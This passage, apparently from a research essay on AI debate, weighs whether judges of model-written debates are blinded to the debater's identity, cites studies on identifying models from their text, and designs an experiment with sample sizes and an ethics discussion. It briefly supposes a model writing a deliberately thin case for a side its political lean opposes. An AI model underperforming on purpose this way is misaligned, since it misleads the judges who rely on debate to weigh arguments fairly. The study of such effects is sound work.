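In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify whether an answer came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. In a similar test with four smaller models, limiting answers to one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Turns in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran with Claude were about that long, so keeping turns short would not prevent such a classifier from identifying the model.

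The classifier was trained on 10,000 texts from each model, but newer models can do something similar without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

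They named the right company for at most 35% of texts from the other eight developers. They usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Removing the name from the prompt may therefore fail to blind a model judge when OpenAI built the debater, and the judge may mistake the debater for GPT when Alibaba built it.

Desai and colleagues asked their models to identify the author, though. A judge that only has to decide who argued better may never work out who wrote the text, or may work it out without letting it affect the verdict. Experiments that name authors to model judges can't show whether judges infer an unnamed author and let that affect the verdict, because researchers usually assume that a judge given no name knows nothing about the source.

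It is much less clear how often people can name a model from a few paragraphs. A judge who uses ChatGPT every day may recognise its writing style, but one who rarely uses chatbots probably won't. Until someone measures this, it seems reasonable to expect blinding to work better on human judges than on the newest model judges.

Style could also reveal that both arguments came from the same model. Sun and colleagues compared answers to the same request and found that two answers from one model shared more words than answers from two different models (0.66 against 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1). Two debaters with opposite instructions would share fewer words, so this clue should be weaker in a debate.

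### What blinding can't fix

Hiding the debater's identity can remove only a discount that depends on who wrote the argument. A judge who is a landlord and has always opposed rent caps will still oppose them when reading an anonymous debate. Judges will also still notice if one argument sounds grudging. If the case for the cap is better, more judges should still vote for it.

Blinding can make things worse if the model argues badly for one side. Suppose its political lean leads it to write a thin case against the cap. A judge who knew of this weakness could look for the missing arguments or decide that the debate had not settled the question. A blinded judge is more likely to assume that the model did its best and that no better case exists. Blinding would then stop the model's reputation from affecting the verdict but increase the effect of its actual lean.

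The strength of this objection depends on the evidence about the particular model. The experiments on whether models argue worse against their own stance gave mixed results, and a judge who has only heard that a model leans left doesn't know how well it argues about housing. A test of how well the model argues each side would help the judge much more than its name would.

### The case for telling judges

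A conflict of interest is a better reason to name the developer. If a debate is about regulating AI companies, a judge can reasonably want to know that one of those companies built the debater. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, supports some form of hiding authors' names only if there is a reliable way to check for such conflicts. In AI debate, the organisers could check for conflicts and tell judges about any they find, while leaving the model unnamed in all other debates.

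Judges who can't check a debater's figures may also want to know how often the model has invented statistics. That history concerns accuracy rather than politics, so the organisers could share it without naming the model.

Critics of blinding also worry that it gives false reassurance. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) describes a critic who calls it "review theater" because reviewers can often work out who wrote a paper and because conferences adopt it instead of harder reforms, such as choosing more representative reviewers. Similarly, a developer could remove the model's name but do nothing about judges who all come from one political party or a debater that argues only one side well.

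A middle way is to hide identities at first and reveal them later. At a 2023 theoretical computer science conference that Shah studied, reviewers wrote their first reviews without knowing the authors, then saw the names and could change their minds. Most said they had not known or been able to guess who the authors were. Changes in score correlated only very weakly with the standing of the authors' institutions, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

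A debate judge could likewise give a verdict, learn which model wrote the arguments, and then revise the verdict if the name seems relevant. Recchia and colleagues mention a similar proposed remedy for confirmation bias, which is to delay showing people a system's own answer. The organisers could compare the two verdicts to see what the name changed. A small change wouldn't prove that judges are unbiased, though, because people may be reluctant to reverse a decision they have just made.

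Another approach is to add information to the name. Ritter's *Countering Misinformation With News Source Ratings* describes an experiment that used experienced journalists' assessments to mark news organisations green for reliable or red for unreliable. A debate could include a note on how well the model's arguments for each side of similar questions had done in blind tests. This would give judges a reason to trust or distrust a particular side, but someone would have to run those tests first.

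### Alternatives to hiding the name

The easiest alternative is to tell judges that someone else chose both positions and that each debater had the same instructions to win. If true, this directly addresses the suspicion of a strawman. But the students in the Castro experiments still saw assigned statements as partly sincere, and Nemeth's work on devil's advocates suggests that judges may discount both debaters because they are playing roles.

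A developer could also run two debates between a model seen as left-leaning and one seen as right-leaning, with the first model arguing for the cap in one debate and against it in the other. If judges simply prefer one model, that preference helps the cap in one debate and hurts it in the other, so averaging the verdicts largely cancels it out.

Swapping sides is useful for measurement or training, where averages matter, but it doesn't protect a person who reads only one of the debates. A judge who distrusts one of the two models also has a reason to favour the other, a problem that using a single model for both sides avoids. And if one model argues much better, it may win both debates, including the one in which it defends the weaker side.

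A third option is to have a separate model rewrite both arguments in one style, removing headings and favourite phrases and making a grudging argument sound as confident as the opposing one. This would probably do more to even out the tone than to hide the author. Sun and colleagues could still identify the original model more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased or translated its answers.

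Some of the remaining clues to a model's identity are in what it chooses to write about. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that a classifier using only a story's narrative choices, not its style, scored 68.4% at telling apart five models and human authors, where chance is 16.7%. An argument about rent control may allow fewer such choices than a story, but the debater still decides which objections to raise and examples to use.

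Rewriting can also change the debate, because the rewriting model may drop a caveat, strengthen a weak claim or add its own political lean. The developer would need to check that each argument kept its facts and that blind readers rated the relative strength of the two cases about the same as before.

For most political questions, the most promising approach for human judges is probably to withhold the model's name until after a first verdict, while telling them that one model argued both assigned positions and disclosing any conflict of interest. This gives judges most of the useful information but holds back the part they are most likely to misuse. Nobody has tested this combination in AI debate, so whether it would change verdicts is a guess.

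### A test with identical transcripts

The direct way to measure the discount is to show the same debate to different judges and change only the name attached to it. Germani and Spitale used this kind of design with model judges, who rated the same statements with and without an author. For debates, it could work as follows:

1. One model argues both sides of several political questions, under the same instructions to win.
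2. The researchers pick some transcripts in which blind judges find the left side stronger, and others in which they find the right side stronger.
3. They recruit Democrats and Republicans and randomly assign each person to a left-reputed name, a right-reputed name or no name.
4. Every judge learns that one model wrote both arguments and that it didn't choose the positions.
5. Each judge picks a winner, then rates the two arguments separately.

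The researchers should survey the judges a few days before the debate on which way they think various models lean politically, because asking just before the debate would draw attention to politics. After the verdict, the researchers should ask the judges who saw no name to guess the model, as Le Goues and colleagues did with reviewers, to check whether hiding the name worked.

The weighting formula used earlier gives a rough idea of what to look for. Suppose judges start undecided and, when no model is named, 60% vote for the cap after a transcript in which the case for it is stronger, and 40% after one in which the case against is stronger. The table treats these shares as levels of confidence, gives the stronger argument a weight of 1.4 and the weaker a weight of 1.0, and applies the same illustrative change of 28% to one or both weights.

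| Judges' reaction | Stronger case for the cap: left name | Stronger case for the cap: right name | Stronger case against: left name | Stronger case against: right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of the name | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Blanket discount | 57% | 57% | 43% | 43% |
| One-sided discount on the opposing side | 66% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Against-lean credit | 53% | 69% | 31% | 47% |

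A blanket discount brings the results of the two transcripts closer together, because judges pay less attention to which side argued better. If judges suspect a strawman and discount the side the debater seems to oppose, their votes shift toward the politics its name suggests, and the cap gets more support under the left name than under the right. Against-lean credit shifts votes the other way.

Researchers can't distinguish every reaction from votes alone. A judge who dismisses a left-reputed model's case for the cap as propaganda moves the verdict away from the cap, but so does a judge who is impressed by the same model's case against it. Researchers can distinguish these reactions by comparing the separate ratings with those given when the model is unnamed. The first reaction lowers the score of the argument for the cap, while the second raises the score of the argument against it.

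Researchers also need to analyse Democratic and Republican judges separately. If judges reject whichever side they dislike, Democrats will move towards the cap and Republicans away from it under either name, and the average may not change. A blanket discount could produce the same split among judges who already have strong opinions, because giving less weight to both arguments leaves them closer to where they started. The ratings should again differ, because a blanket discount would lower the scores of both arguments, while rejecting the disliked side would lower only one.

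Real model names also carry associations besides politics. If a study uses ChatGPT as the left-reputed name and Grok as the right-reputed one, judges may think one is the better model. Adding some debates on nonpolitical questions would help separate the two effects. If judges also dismiss arguments under the same name in those debates, the cause is probably not the name's political reputation.

### How many judges it would take

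A difference between two groups can arise by chance, so the study has to be large enough to tell a real shift from noise. The usual approximation for the number of judges in each group is:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the share voting for the cap without a shift, and d is the shift the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning a study of this size would detect a real shift of size d four times out of five. With p at 50%, the formula reduces to about 3.92 / d².

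Detecting a shift of 5 percentage points (d = 0.05) would take about 1,570 judges per group, and detecting a 10-point shift would take about 390. Two parties and three versions of the name make six groups, so the whole study would need about 9,400 judges to detect a 5-point shift within each party, or about 2,350 for a 10-point shift. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 participants, so a study of roughly that size could find a large effect but would probably miss a modest one.

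Comparing the left and right names with each other is more efficient than comparing either with no name. If the two names move the vote by 5 points in opposite directions, the gap between them is 10 points, and detecting it takes only 390 judges per group. The group without a name is still useful because it shows which name is responsible for the gap.

A blanket discount would be much harder to detect from votes. In the table, it moves each result by only 3 points, and detecting a shift that small would take more than 4,000 judges per group. Ratings of the arguments should reveal it with fewer judges. After DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning, people rated ChatGPT's arguments 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and about 165 judges per group would be enough to detect a drop of that size.

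These numbers hold only if every judge notices the name and understands its politics. If a quarter of judges don't, a 5-point effect shrinks to 3.75 points and the number needed per group rises to about 2,800. Morabito and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by making participants answer three questions about the model's description before they could start. These questions ensure that people have read the label, but they also make it more prominent than in ordinary use.

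Each judge could read several debates under the same name, which would reduce the number of judges needed. But one person's verdicts tend to be similar, so five verdicts from one judge provide less information than one verdict from each of five judges. The debates should also cover several subjects, since a result for rent control alone might depend on how well the model argues about housing.

### Labels that aren't true

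If judges read the same transcript under two different names, at least one name must be false. There is some precedent for this kind of deception. Morabito and colleagues told some participants that they were using a weaker or stronger model than they actually were, with approval from a research ethics board and the participants' informed consent.

False political labels are more sensitive because they could affect what people think about a public issue, and they attribute words to a company whose model never wrote them. Researchers would have to tell every judge the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their answers. They should also avoid running the study just before a vote on one of the questions. Telling judges the truth may not fully undo the label's effect, as Berinsky's work on the death panel rumour suggests.

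Researchers can avoid false names by copying the design of the Gallup experiments. They would take real debates by a model seen as left-leaning and a model seen as right-leaning, and show judges each debate with either the model's real name or no name. The wording stays the same within each comparison, so any change in the verdict comes from the name. Comparing the effects of the two names requires subtracting one difference from another, which doubles the number of judges needed. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two effects would take about 3,140 judges per group.

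DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings suggest a cheaper design that requires no false claims about who wrote the arguments. Some judges would read about Sam Altman's support for Joe Biden's re-election and others about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, before they all judged the same debate, argued by the same OpenAI model. Each description would be true but selective, so the researchers should tell judges afterwards what it left out.
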